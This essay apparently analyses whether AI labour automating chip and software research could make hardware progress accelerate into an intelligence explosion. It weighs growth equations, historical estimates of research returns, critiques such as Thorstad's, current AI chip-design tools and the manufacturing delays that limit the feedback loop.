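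Solomonoff considered R = 0.1 a plausible case. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars and would be a thousand times cheaper forty years later. Ten thousand such machines would then cost 100 million dollars, and a yearly budget of ten million would buy a tenth of them. In the exact solution, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to grow tenfold and 10.9 years to grow a hundredfold. At 10.9 years, computing power per dollar is doubling every two weeks.

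Solomonoff's four-year doubling time was pessimistic by historical standards. Replacing it with eighteen months and keeping R at 0.1 cuts the time to reach infinity from 11.0 years to 5.6. That is still much longer than the three years the speed explosion takes from the same starting point, mainly because the machine researchers have to be bought.

The weakest assumption is that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the growth rate, however advanced the chips already are. Solomonoff expected the equations to break down before they reached infinity. He saw the risk in the falling cost of computing, since past declines had repeatedly depended on radically new technologies. He therefore forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

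### The growth equation

One equation covers steady growth, growth that slows down and growth that speeds up:

dA/dt = k·Aⁿ

A is the quantity that improves, such as chip performance. The constant k sets the starting pace, and n determines how the pace changes as A grows. The next doubling takes time proportional to A^(1−n), so each doubling takes 2^(1−n) times as long as the last. This ratio is q in the earlier tables.

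When n is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When n equals 1, growth is exponential. When n is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if A starts at 1, it reaches infinity after 1/(k(n − 1)) years. In the table, k is 0.462, so A would double every eighteen months if its initial growth rate stayed constant.

| n | q | Time to grow 1,000× | Time to infinity |
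| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 133 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 15 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 10.8 years | 21.6 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 4.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |

The speed explosion has n = 2. One factor of A comes from the exponential growth that a fixed group of researchers produces, and the other comes from their thinking A times as fast. The equation reaches infinity after 2.2 years, compared with three for the series, because every small improvement speeds up research immediately, so even the first doubling takes only 13 months. In the series, researchers get faster chips only when a doubling is complete, which is closer to how companies introduce chips, though still generous.

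In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest feedback that would still drive computing power to infinity. His equations relate computing power, V, to "world knowledge", W. If every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W, and people add knowledge at a steady pace, the result is ordinary Moore's law. If computers instead produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to V, the result is a singularity, the mathematical term for a point where a quantity becomes infinite.

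Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, because new inventions often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their benefits. If computing power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as W², which again leads to a singularity. This surprised Moravec, who hadn't expected such a mild function to produce one.

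Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that any exponent above 1 is enough to produce a singularity. If n = 1 + 1/m, the singularity comes after m units of time, where a unit is the time in which A would grow 2.7-fold at its initial rate. For an eighteen-month doubling time, that unit is 2.2 years. With an exponent of 1.01, the singularity is 216 years away, so whether n is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes almost no difference to the next decade.

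Growth can also keep accelerating yet stay finite at every date. Moravec found that multiplying A by 1 + ln A, instead of raising A to a higher power, gives an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast growth.

This makes it risky to extrapolate from a few shrinking doubling times. Ord considers a capability whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, which gives growth of e^(0.05t²) after t months. The first doubling takes 3.7 months and the second 1.5, so q appears to be 0.41. The formula T/(1 − q) then gives infinite capability after 6.4 months. But A has grown only about 7.5-fold by then, because later doubling times shrink much less and q rises towards 1.

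The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Thorstad names among the main philosophical defences of the idea, puts the same question as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If AI does all the work, optimization power grows in proportion to A. With constant recalcitrance, n is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to A, the two cancel and A grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls as 1/A, n is 2, as in the speed explosion.

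Bostrom's ratio is useful because it separates effort from difficulty, which he calls recalcitrance, and a forecast can be wrong about either. But we can't use it to predict anything until someone measures recalcitrance, and the only way to do that is to compare past progress with past effort. Those measurements come from human research on much less advanced technology.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes three outcomes: a fizzle, a combustion and an explosion. In a combustion, AI gradually moves the economy to a higher rate of exponential growth. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that the world economy would then have a doubling time of between a month and a year. A month is shorter than the five weeks that a thousandfold gain in a year requires. Very short doubling times can therefore come from either a high enough n or a large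 enough jump in the constant k.

### Faster researchers or more of them

The speed explosion assumes that a chip with twice the performance makes a digital researcher think twice as fast. This was a natural assumption when Yudkowsky wrote the 1996 essay, because clock speeds were still rising quickly. Since they levelled off, chips have gained performance mainly by doing more operations at once. *Sustained Strong Recursion* deals with this by assuming that brains are so parallel that simulated ones could use the extra circuits to think faster.

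Language models can turn only part of a chip's added performance into faster thinking, because how fast a single copy writes depends heavily on memory bandwidth. From NVIDIA's P100 to its B300, bandwidth grew 10.5-fold, while 16-bit performance grew 118-fold. For a model of fixed size on a single chip, that allows about 3.4 doublings of thinking speed from 6.9 doublings of performance. The remaining factor of 11 is useful mostly for running more copies in parallel.

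This is a rough limit, and engineers have ways around it. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data to be read to a quarter, though they can do that only once. Splitting a model across several chips combines their bandwidth, but it takes more chips and adds delays as signals pass between them. Developers may also use better hardware to run larger models, which can make each copy more capable without making it any faster. Still, doubling peak performance does not necessarily double thinking speed.

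Running more copies of the same software in parallel is valuable too, and Davidson and colleagues compare it to hiring more researchers. But *Sustained Strong Recursion* points out that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, although both groups put in the same number of working years. Some discoveries have to come in order, since the result of one experiment determines which to try next.

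Economists describe this with an exponent, λ. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and λ is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. Researchers who think twice as fast, with experiments that also run twice as fast, simply do everything in half the time, so for them λ is 1. Combining λ with diminishing returns, β, gives the exponent in the growth equation:

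n = 1 + λ − β

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The following example uses illustrative values for both, and assumes that research labour grows in proportion to chip performance and that the first doubling takes eighteen months.

| | Faster thinking (λ = 1) | More copies (λ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No diminishing returns (β = 0) | q = 0.50; 1,000× in 3 years | q = 0.71; 1,000× in 5 years |
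| Strong diminishing returns (β = 0.7) | q = 0.81; 1,000× in 7 years | q = 1.15; 1,000× in 30 years |

In the first row, having more copies instead of faster ones only delays the explosion. In the second row, it prevents the explosion because each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The old speed models left out diminishing returns, so they may have greatly understated how much the difference between speed and number of copies matters.

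Solomonoff thought that λ might be well above 1 for machines. Human scientists can share their ideas only through the limited medium of language, whereas the parts of one large machine could access each other in full detail. A machine n times larger might then be much more than n times as productive. This argument applies to larger minds rather than more numerous ones, and copies of today's language models mostly exchange findings as text, much as people do. But unlike a new human scientist, a new copy needs no training and starts with all of the original's knowledge.

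Even with λ = 0.5, enough copies could supply the initial jump in speed. Cutting the doubling time from eighteen months to five weeks requires a fifteenfold increase in pace, and so 15², or 225, times as many researchers. The 20 million researcher-equivalents that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI's compute would be 225 times a human workforce of about 90,000. If λ were 0.3, the same jump would require more than 8,000 times as many researchers, and 20 million would be enough only if the human workforce were smaller than about 2,400. Either way, the new pace would last only if the number of copies grew at least as fast as chip research got harder.

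## Judging whether AI researchers could speed up chip progress

Better chips would let a fixed budget run more AI researchers, who could then work on the next chips. But each improvement in chips has so far taken more research than the one before. Progress would accelerate if, with each doubling of chip performance, the supply of AI labour grew faster than the research needed for the next doubling.

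Suppose each doubling of performance takes 2^β times as much research as the last, where β measures how strongly returns diminish. If each doubling also gives the industry twice as much AI labour, the next one takes 2^β / 2, or 2^(β−1), times as long, so doubling times get shorter if β is below 1. Economists often write the same condition as r > 1, where r = 1/β is the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of research input.

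### Counting the research behind Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known measurement of β for chips. They compared the growth in transistors per chip between 1971 and 2014 with the research effort behind it. To measure that effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so spending on laboratories and materials counts as if it had paid for salaries. Some companies, such as IBM and Samsung, also do a lot of research unrelated to chips, so the economists used patents to estimate the share that went to chips.

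Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout the period, while research effort rose 18-fold. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. With growth constant, productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, which is 6.8% a year, or a halving about every ten years. They kept the 18-fold figure in the published version (2020).

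The 18-fold increase in research effort came with a very large improvement in chips, though people often cite it as evidence that chip progress is slowing. In 43 years, the number of transistors doubled 21.5 times, while research effort doubled only 4.2 times. Dividing 4.2 by 21.5 gives a β of 0.19, which Bloom and colleagues round to 0.2. Each doubling of transistor count therefore took only about 15% more research than the last, and each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of transistor count.

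The estimate depends on whose research counts:

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | β | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the semiconductor share of each company's research | 8× | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| Baseline | 18× | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| All research by chip companies, with conglomerates given less weight | 26× | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Intel and AMD only | 352× | 0.39 | 2.5 |

The last row mostly reflects the growth of two companies that were tiny at the start. Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, and it benefited from what everyone else discovered. Even with this extreme choice, β stays well below 1.

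Chips have an unusually low β. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly, rather than because ideas for better chips were especially hard to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, questions whether "harder" is the right word. By its count, 25 times as many researchers as in 1970 were working to increase chip density from 32 million to 64 million times its 1970 level. Measured in transistors added, each achieved over a million times as much as a researcher in 1970.

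AI developers care more about performance per dollar than about transistor counts. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r for performance per dollar by dividing the growth rate of performance per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative inflation-adjusted research spending. The growth rates in the table are continuously compounded, so 28% corresponds to a doubling time of 2.5 years.

| Period | Growth of performance per dollar | Growth of cumulative research | r |
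| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson uses 5.2 as the central estimate. It matches the r for transistor counts, but this is partly a coincidence, because the two calculations use different outputs, years and ways of adding up research.

### How fast the loop would run

With β = 0.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.8), or 0.57, times as long as the last. If the first takes 18 months, the second takes 10.3 months, the third 5.9 and the fourth 3.4. By the formula for shrinking doubling times, infinitely many doublings would take 1.5 / (1 − 0.574), or about 3.5 years. The first ten would take all but five days of that, and the tenth would have to happen in less than four days.

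This calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that each better chip immediately replaces every older one. The total rises to 5.9 years if the first doubling takes 2.5 years, which is how long performance per dollar has taken to double since the early 2010s.

Duplicated work would slow the loop but not stop it. If λ, the exponent that adjusts for duplication, is 0.5, the historical 18-fold rise in effort amounted to only a 4.2-fold rise in useful research, which halves the estimate of β to about 0.1. The ratio of λ to β estimated from the historical data is about five whatever the value of λ, so λ is still greater than β and progress still accelerates. However, each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last, and the total time becomes about six years.

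Most of the speed in the first year would have to come from the sudden arrival of AI labour. At the recent growth rate, a year of chip research adds about 5.4% to all the research the industry has ever done. Ten doublings of performance at r = 5.2 require cumulative research to grow 3.8-fold. To do that in a year, the industry would need 52 times its present research effort. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the industry's research spending at about $70 billion a year, which would pay for 350,000 researchers at $200,000 each. Fifty-two times as many is 18 million, close to the 20 million researcher-equivalents that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI's compute. That much research labour is therefore not obviously out of reach, although the comparison assumes that no work is duplicated and that all of OpenAI's compute goes to chip research.

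Extra funding alone would take much longer to speed up chip progress. The *Takeoff speeds report* guesses that an all-out effort could make research spending grow by about 17% a year. In the long run, performance per dollar would then double about every nine months. But a higher budget takes many years to change the growth rate of cumulative research spending, because decades of past research make up most of the total.

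### How much of the research AI has to do

AI could accelerate chip progress before it can do every part of chip research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. They derive a condition for growth to become faster than exponential, which they call explosive. It weighs three things:

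- the technological feedback loop, in which better technology makes research more productive
- the economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research
- diminishing returns, which the two loops together have to overcome.

A simplified version with only the technological loop shows how the condition works. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI does, and suppose that doubling AI labour multiplies the total research input by 2^f. Growth in effective compute is then explosive if

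f(chips) × r(chips) + f(software) × r(software) > 1

With chip research alone and r = 5, AI has to do more than 20% of the tasks. At exactly 20%, doubling AI labour multiplies research input by 2^0.2, a 15% increase, which just covers the extra difficulty of the next doubling. If AI does the same share of software research, and r for software is 1, the condition becomes 6f > 1, where f is that share, and the threshold falls to 17%. Adding software lowers the threshold only slightly because r is much higher for chips in these estimates.

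These thresholds are low, but crossing one does not make progress fast. The table shows the chip loop on its own, assuming a fixed number of human researchers and a first doubling that takes 18 months.

| Share of chip research that AI does | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | All doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.07 | 21 years | never |
| 20% | 1 | 15 years | never |
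| 25% | 0.97 | 13 years | 44 years |
| 50% | 0.81 | 7 years | 8 years |
| 100% | 0.57 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |

At 25%, growth is explosive in the mathematical sense, but during the first decade it would look much like an ordinary steady trend. It would be explosive in the everyday sense only if AI did most of the work.

The threshold is lower still because better chips earn more revenue, and companies spend part of it on research. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort grew by about 0.19 doublings for each doubling of transistor count, just enough to keep progress steady. If better chips had paid for all of that growth, the threshold would be zero, and any automation would make progress accelerate. Some of the money must have come from general economic growth, so the threshold for chip research is probably between zero and 20%.

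In the simulation that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. The simplified condition suggests why 5% can matter. Software alone contributes 1 × 1, which puts growth exactly at the threshold, and chips add 0.05 × 5, for a total of 1.25. The result therefore depends heavily on both full automation of software research and high returns to chip research.

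The simplified condition also assumes that plentiful AI labour can partly make up for scarce human labour and equipment. If it can't, the tasks that AI doesn't do limit how fast progress can go. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That is hard to achieve for chips, because some of the remaining tasks involve running experiments in a factory.

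### Testing the factor of five

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimate about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop would accelerate on its own, and a 75% chance for chips and software together. Both figures leave aside regulation and conflict. If r were known to be five, the chance for chips alone should be higher than 65%. They are less confident because AI would supply only the thinking, while the historical estimate of r covers all research inputs, and because returns should fall as chips approach physical limits.

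The historical estimate is also less certain than its decimal places suggest. For 1970 to 2018, the *Takeoff speeds report* uses only three readings of performance per dollar, from 1970, 2008 and 2018. It extends the research data past 2015 by assuming that recent growth continued. The report describes the numbers in this part as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

A larger problem is deciding which research produced the progress. The estimate for GPUs divides their improvement by the growth of research across the whole semiconductor industry, which was 5.4% a year. NVIDIA's own research budget grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, and dividing by that gives an r of only 2. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because much of the improvement came from manufacturers such as TSMC, whose research grew by only 4–5% a year. But research at ASML, which makes the most advanced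 chip-printing machines, grew 17% a year from 2016 to 2021.

Despite the slowdown since 2000, r is still well above 1 if research grew 5.4% a year. The doubling time for ordinary processors' performance per watt rose from 1.6 years to 2.6, but 2.6 years still implies an r of 4.9. For AI chips, the doubling time is 2.8 years without their one-time gains, which implies an r of 4.6. For r to fall to 1, the doubling time would have to be 13 years. If research input instead grew as fast as NVIDIA's budget, that threshold would be five years, which is much closer to the slower trends in the data, such as memory bandwidth's doubling time of 2.7 to 3.4 years.

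The fall in r from 7.1 to 4.3 is still a reason for caution. An estimate of returns made in 2008 would have been about two-thirds too high for the following decade. AI researchers would start with the problems that human engineers have not yet solved, and a thousandfold improvement would take chips much further from the technology on which the estimates are based.

A more serious difficulty is that chip progress may also depend on factories and experiments, which could lower r from about five to about one. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the industry's spending on factories and equipment in the early 2020s at $130 billion a year, almost twice its research budget. If progress needs both kinds of spending in those proportions, research accounts for 35% of the input, and r for research alone is 5.2 × 0.35, or 1.8. If only half of the research budget pays for thinking, and the rest for test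 chips and laboratory equipment, r drops to 0.9 and the loop no longer accelerates. This calculation is pessimistic, because much of the $130 billion buys capacity to make more of the same chips.

The calculation still assumes that more thinking can partly make up for missing equipment. In a stricter case, physical experiments take 30% of research time, AI makes everything else instantaneous and the amount of equipment stays fixed. The first doubling then takes 5.4 months instead of 18. After that, extra AI labour makes no difference, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last because it needs more experiments. Ten doublings take nine years instead of the usual fifteen, which is still far too slow to be an explosion.

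AI might reduce the need for experiments by simulating them or choosing them better. A company with millions of AI researchers would have to economise on test wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers try out new processes, so it would have more reason to replace experiments with thinking than companies with human researchers have had. How far it could do so is probably the most important unknown in this part of the argument. Past spending data are of little help in estimating this, because thinking has never been as cheap relative to equipment as it would be for such a company.

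Another uncertainty is that r may be too high for forecasting, because some chip improvements may come from progress in other sciences. Bloom and colleagues note that a discovery in materials science can improve chips without appearing in the industry's research spending. They point out that this would make chip research look more productive, so it can't explain the decline they found. But if AI made chip research fifty times larger while materials science continued at its old pace, the industry would soon use up the discoveries it had been getting from outside.

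Together, these tests make Forethought's 65% look reasonable for the case where AI can do all the thinking. There is fairly strong evidence that ideas for better chips get harder to find only slowly, but much weaker evidence that more ideas would be enough.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad draws a very different conclusion from the same data. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity as a prime example and expects AI research to follow the same pattern. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents". He thinks even weakly diminishing returns would put strong downward pressure on growth when compounded over many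 rounds of improvement.

Thorstad is right that AI researchers would also find chip improvements increasingly hard to make, but the amount of AI labour would compound too. With β = 0.2, the doubling after the first ten takes four times as much research as the first did. By then, AI labour that keeps pace with chip performance would have grown 1,024-fold. After twenty doublings, the next takes 16 times as much research as the first, while labour would have grown about a million-fold. Diminishing returns would stop acceleration only if labour grew more slowly than difficulty, and the data Thorstad cites suggest that difficulty grows slowly.

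The objection is stronger if better chips don't produce proportionally more research. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper points out that the number of transistors on the best circuits grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. On problems such as chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential hardware improvements have brought only linear gains in performance.

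Chip progress will keep accelerating only if AI labour grows by more than 15% with each doubling of chip performance. Linear growth in labour would eventually fall below that rate. If each doubling added as much research labour as the starting workforce, doubling times would fall from 18 months to about six months by the seventh doubling, then lengthen. The first ten doublings would take 6.6 years, so chip progress would average more than twice its previous speed over that period, but the acceleration would not last.

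Whether gains are linear depends on how developers use the extra compute. Chess ratings measure how well one program plays, so running a second copy does not raise them. A research organisation can give the second copy a different problem. The value of extra copies was also the main point of disagreement in an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and a co-author's reply to philosophical critics. One reader objected that identical AI systems, unlike newly hired researchers, bring no new ideas or training. The co-author answered by imagining unlimited copies of a talented researcher called Ava. A company that hires more people eventually has to accept less able ones, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can learn a new speciality. The reader replied that a company staffed only with Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots and become a "groupthink factory".

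Very large numbers of AI copies might duplicate each other's work, and no one has tested how research output grows with a million of them. But the feedback loop between AI research and chip progress would stop accelerating only if doubling AI labour added less than 15% to useful research, so it could keep accelerating even if much of the work were wasted. Duplication is therefore a weaker objection than the shortage of equipment, which would remain even if every copy had original ideas.

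Thorstad also argues that claims of sustained explosive growth need unusually strong evidence, and that a single bottleneck is enough to slow a process down. By Amdahl's law, if AI can't speed up a tenth of the work, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This is the stronger part of his case against a chip-driven explosion. *Rebooting the singularity* replies in part that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. A tenfold speed-up that then levelled off would not satisfy the equations for a singularity, but it would cut an eighteen-month doubling time to less than two months.

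### What AI does in chip design now

AI already helps design the chips it runs on. The best-known example is AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021. Engineers have to arrange a chip's many blocks so that the wires between them stay short and signals arrive on time. AlphaChip learned to do this by trial and error, and improved with practice on earlier chips. Google has used its layouts in several generations of TPUs. For Trillium, announced in 2024, Google reported that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks and shortened the wires by 6.2% compared with layouts by human experts.

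Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, disputed how much of an advance this was, finding that older optimisation methods and commercial software often did as well or better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped the system's usual pre-training. Either way, the gain is small. Even if 6.2% shorter wires made a chip 6.2% faster, which is a generous assumption, that would be less than a tenth of a doubling.

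AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on a wider range of problems. It uses language models to propose changes to computer code and keeps those that score well in automatic tests. In one case, it found unnecessary bits in a TPU circuit that multiplies tables of numbers. Google's engineers checked the simplified circuit and included it in a forthcoming chip. By 2026, AI agents could handle much longer stretches of the design process. That year, the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a simple processor in twelve hours. The layout used an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no factory could have produced the chip from that layout.

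Design work suits AI because software can check much of it within hours. Davidson and colleagues expect the rest of chip research to be harder to automate than software research. Its tasks are more varied, and experienced engineers at companies such as TSMC and ASML pass much of the knowledge on to apprentices, so AI developers have little of it to train on. Testing a new material or printing method also requires making something and measuring it. To reach the 20% threshold, AI would have to do a fifth of the whole industry's research, and the shorter wires and simpler circuits it has produced so far amount to much less than that.

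## Counting the delay between a better chip and the next one

A better chip can speed up research on its successor only after someone has manufactured it, installed it and put AI to work on it. The estimate that fully automated chip research could produce runaway growth within about 3.5 years omits this delay. In that estimate, each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the last, so the tenth takes less than four days, although a wafer now spends months in the factory.

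### One round of the loop

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the development of a chip into thirteen steps, from the first plan to volume production. Engineers choose the chip's overall structure and describe its circuits in code. They then verify the design by checking, before manufacture, that it works as intended. Verification can take up to 70% of the effort, because fixing a mistake in finished silicon takes months and costs tens of millions of dollars for new masks, the stencils that print the circuits. Once the design passes, software turns it into a layout of transistors and wires. Sending that layout to the factory is called tape-out.

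A custom chip usually takes one and a half to two years to reach tape-out, according to Tom's Hardware. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years for fast chips on the newest manufacturing processes. The first test chips come back 8 to 12 weeks later, and engineers often find faults that require a corrected version. In volume production, wafers then spend three to four months in the factory. Epoch AI estimates that another ten weeks pass between a finished wafer and the sale of the chip, mostly for packaging and final tests. Once installed, the new chips can run existing models immediately, while training a new model takes about three months more.

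| Step | Quick case | Slower case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design and verification | 9 months | 24 months |
| First test chips | 2 months | 3 months |
| Testing and corrections | 3 months | 9 months (one new version) |
| Volume manufacture | 3 months | 4 months |
| Cutting, packaging and final tests | 2 months | 3 months |
| Installation (assumed) | 1 month | 4 months |
| Training a new model | – | 3 months |
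| Total | 20 months | 50 months |

These totals are rough because many steps overlap. The four steps from first test chips to final tests add up to ten months in the quick case. NVIDIA's Rubin took about that long to go from tape-out in October 2025 to first shipments in August 2026.

The nine months for design come from OpenAI (2026), which reports that Jalapeño, the first chip it designed for itself, took that long to go from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about sixteen months because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began to hire the team. Tape-out came in November 2025. By late August 2026, engineers had been working with the first samples for three months, and a second version with about 25% better performance per watt was in the factory. OpenAI expected to deploy the first chips by the end of 2026, but most of the output is not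 due until late 2027.

Jalapeño's round therefore lasts about three and a half years, and two of those years come after tape-out. Even if AI had designed the chip instantly, the round would have been only about 40% shorter.

New chips appear more often than this because companies work on several generations at once. In a news report reposted on SemiWiki, Jun He, who runs advanced packaging at TSMC, said that everything from design to mass production now has to fit into a single year. That seems to be a target rather than a typical duration, since the work after tape-out alone took ten months for Rubin. Overlapping projects do not shorten the loop, however, because the AI that helps design this year's chip still runs on chips whose design began years earlier.

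### How long it takes to replace the old chips

One new chip adds little research labour, so the delay also includes the time needed to make new chips in large numbers. Davidson and colleagues note that a factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but estimate that it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. They base this on NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every twelve months.

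This delay depends on how much better the new chips are. At the recent rate of sales growth, the world's stock of AI computing power equals about 1.1 years of output. If a new chip is twice as fast and factories make the same number, the new chips match the old stock's computing power in under seven months. If it is ten times as fast, this takes about six weeks. A developer can also use the first chips produced for its own research. A year is therefore a fair estimate of the delay for ordinary improvements but too long for very large ones.

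### Slower and faster loops

The delay for a new chip design falls between those for software changes and for new manufacturing equipment.

| Change | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| Better tools or instructions around an existing model | seconds to days |
| Training a new model | 3 months |
| New chip design on an existing process | 20 to 50 months |
| New manufacturing process | over 3 years |
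| New chip factory, including the rise to full output | 3 to 5 years |
| Successor to today's chip-printing technology | decades |

The figure for a new process comes from Intel's 18A. Early customers had a preliminary design kit, the files that describe what a process can make, in September 2022. Intel launched its first processors on 18A in January 2026, three years and four months later. The factory figure is the sum of two estimates that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave to investors in April 2026. He said a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to bring up to speed, with "no shortcuts" (quoted in Nenni, 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*).

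New processes also bring smaller gains than they used to. TSMC began volume production on its N2 process in late 2025 and plans to start on the next full generation, A14, in 2028. At the same speed, A14 should use 25–30% less power than N2, which would raise performance per watt by 33–43%, or about half a doubling. If new processes were the only source of progress, efficiency would double every four to eight years. Any faster improvement has to come from better designs, which are limited to what the current process offers.

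### Which delays AI could shorten

Design and verification offer the largest savings, because engineers do them almost entirely in software. According to Tom's Hardware, Wei also says that chip designers need two to three years to learn how to build a complex chip on a new process. Much of what they learn is know-how that AI could pick up faster and copy from one project to the next. AI that made fewer mistakes would save the months that each corrected version takes.

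Jalapeño is tentative evidence that this has begun. Shan and colleagues take its schedule as a sign that AI is speeding up chip design, but Broadcom, which helped build the chip, also saves time by reusing circuits across its customers' designs. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance had reduced the area of the chip's main arithmetic circuits by 8–10%. The clearest speed-up came after manufacture, in the chip's software. OpenAI's coding agent wrote much of the low-level code, and at some settings the chip's output more than doubled in less than two weeks.

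More computing power can also shorten some steps at the factory. TSMC calculates its masks on NVIDIA's chips, which improves either the cost or the time of that work by 20–50%, according to IT-Online.

Some of the delay is due to scarce manufacturing capacity. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* reports that customers have to commit to production about six months before it starts, and up to a year before delivery. A government or company that controlled a factory could skip this wait for its own chips. Customers can also pay for "hot lots", priority wafers that finish several weeks sooner. This suggests that wafers spend part of their three to four months in production waiting in line, though a factory can't prioritize all of them at once.

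The physical work is harder to speed up. A wafer goes through thousands of processing steps, mostly one after another, and adding researchers doesn't make a layer of metal form faster. Reliability tests run chips hot for 72 to 168 hours on average to expose early failures. Even if AI designed a perfect chip instantly, manufacturing, packaging and installing it would take about six months at today's speeds. Building factories and power connections takes years. Robots might eventually build them faster, and some datacentres already avoid the wait for the grid by generating their own electricity.

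Davidson and colleagues consider much shorter delays possible in the long run. They point out that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in about a day, and think machines could conceivably produce computing power as fast one day. They add that, unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. The comparison makes it hard to rule out very fast production, but it is little help in estimating how soon an industry that needs months for each wafer could reach that speed.

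### Generation time and doubling time

Ord calls the time to go once around a feedback loop its generation time. It is related to doubling time by

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per round)

where a gain of 4 means that capability quadruples. A round that takes two years and quadruples performance has the same doubling time, one year, as a round that takes one year and doubles it. For most purposes the two are interchangeable, but not for deciding whether growth can reach a singularity, becoming infinite by a finite date.

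Ord proves that a loop made of separate rounds has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time
- the gains add up to more than any finite level.

Suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into one year. If each round adds 1 to capability, capability passes every finite level before the year is over, even though the gain per round never grows.

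Now suppose every round takes a year, and capability doubles in the first year, then rises 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold in the next three. After four years it has grown 32,768-fold, and its doubling time has fallen from twelve months to six weeks. If this pattern continues, the doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but there is no singularity, because by any date only a finite number of rounds have finished and each has added a finite amount.

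Generation time also has to fall fast enough. If round n takes one year divided by n, the rounds last 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, and more than 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years. But infinitely many can't fit into a finite period, because their total length grows without limit. If the rounds shorten very slightly faster, with round n taking one year divided by n^1.01, infinitely many fit into about 101 years.

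In the smooth growth equations of earlier models, every tiny improvement speeds up research immediately, which hides this condition. Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the tools around itself, already take only seconds, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the AI changes.

If generation time has a floor and each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, Ord thinks an explosion could go through these phases:

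- Phase 0: human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
- Phase 1: AI takes over the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
- Phase 2: rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
- Phase 3: capability approaches a ceiling and growth levels off.

Growth would be faster than exponential only in phase 1. If each round added a fixed amount instead of multiplying capability, growth in phase 2 would be linear.

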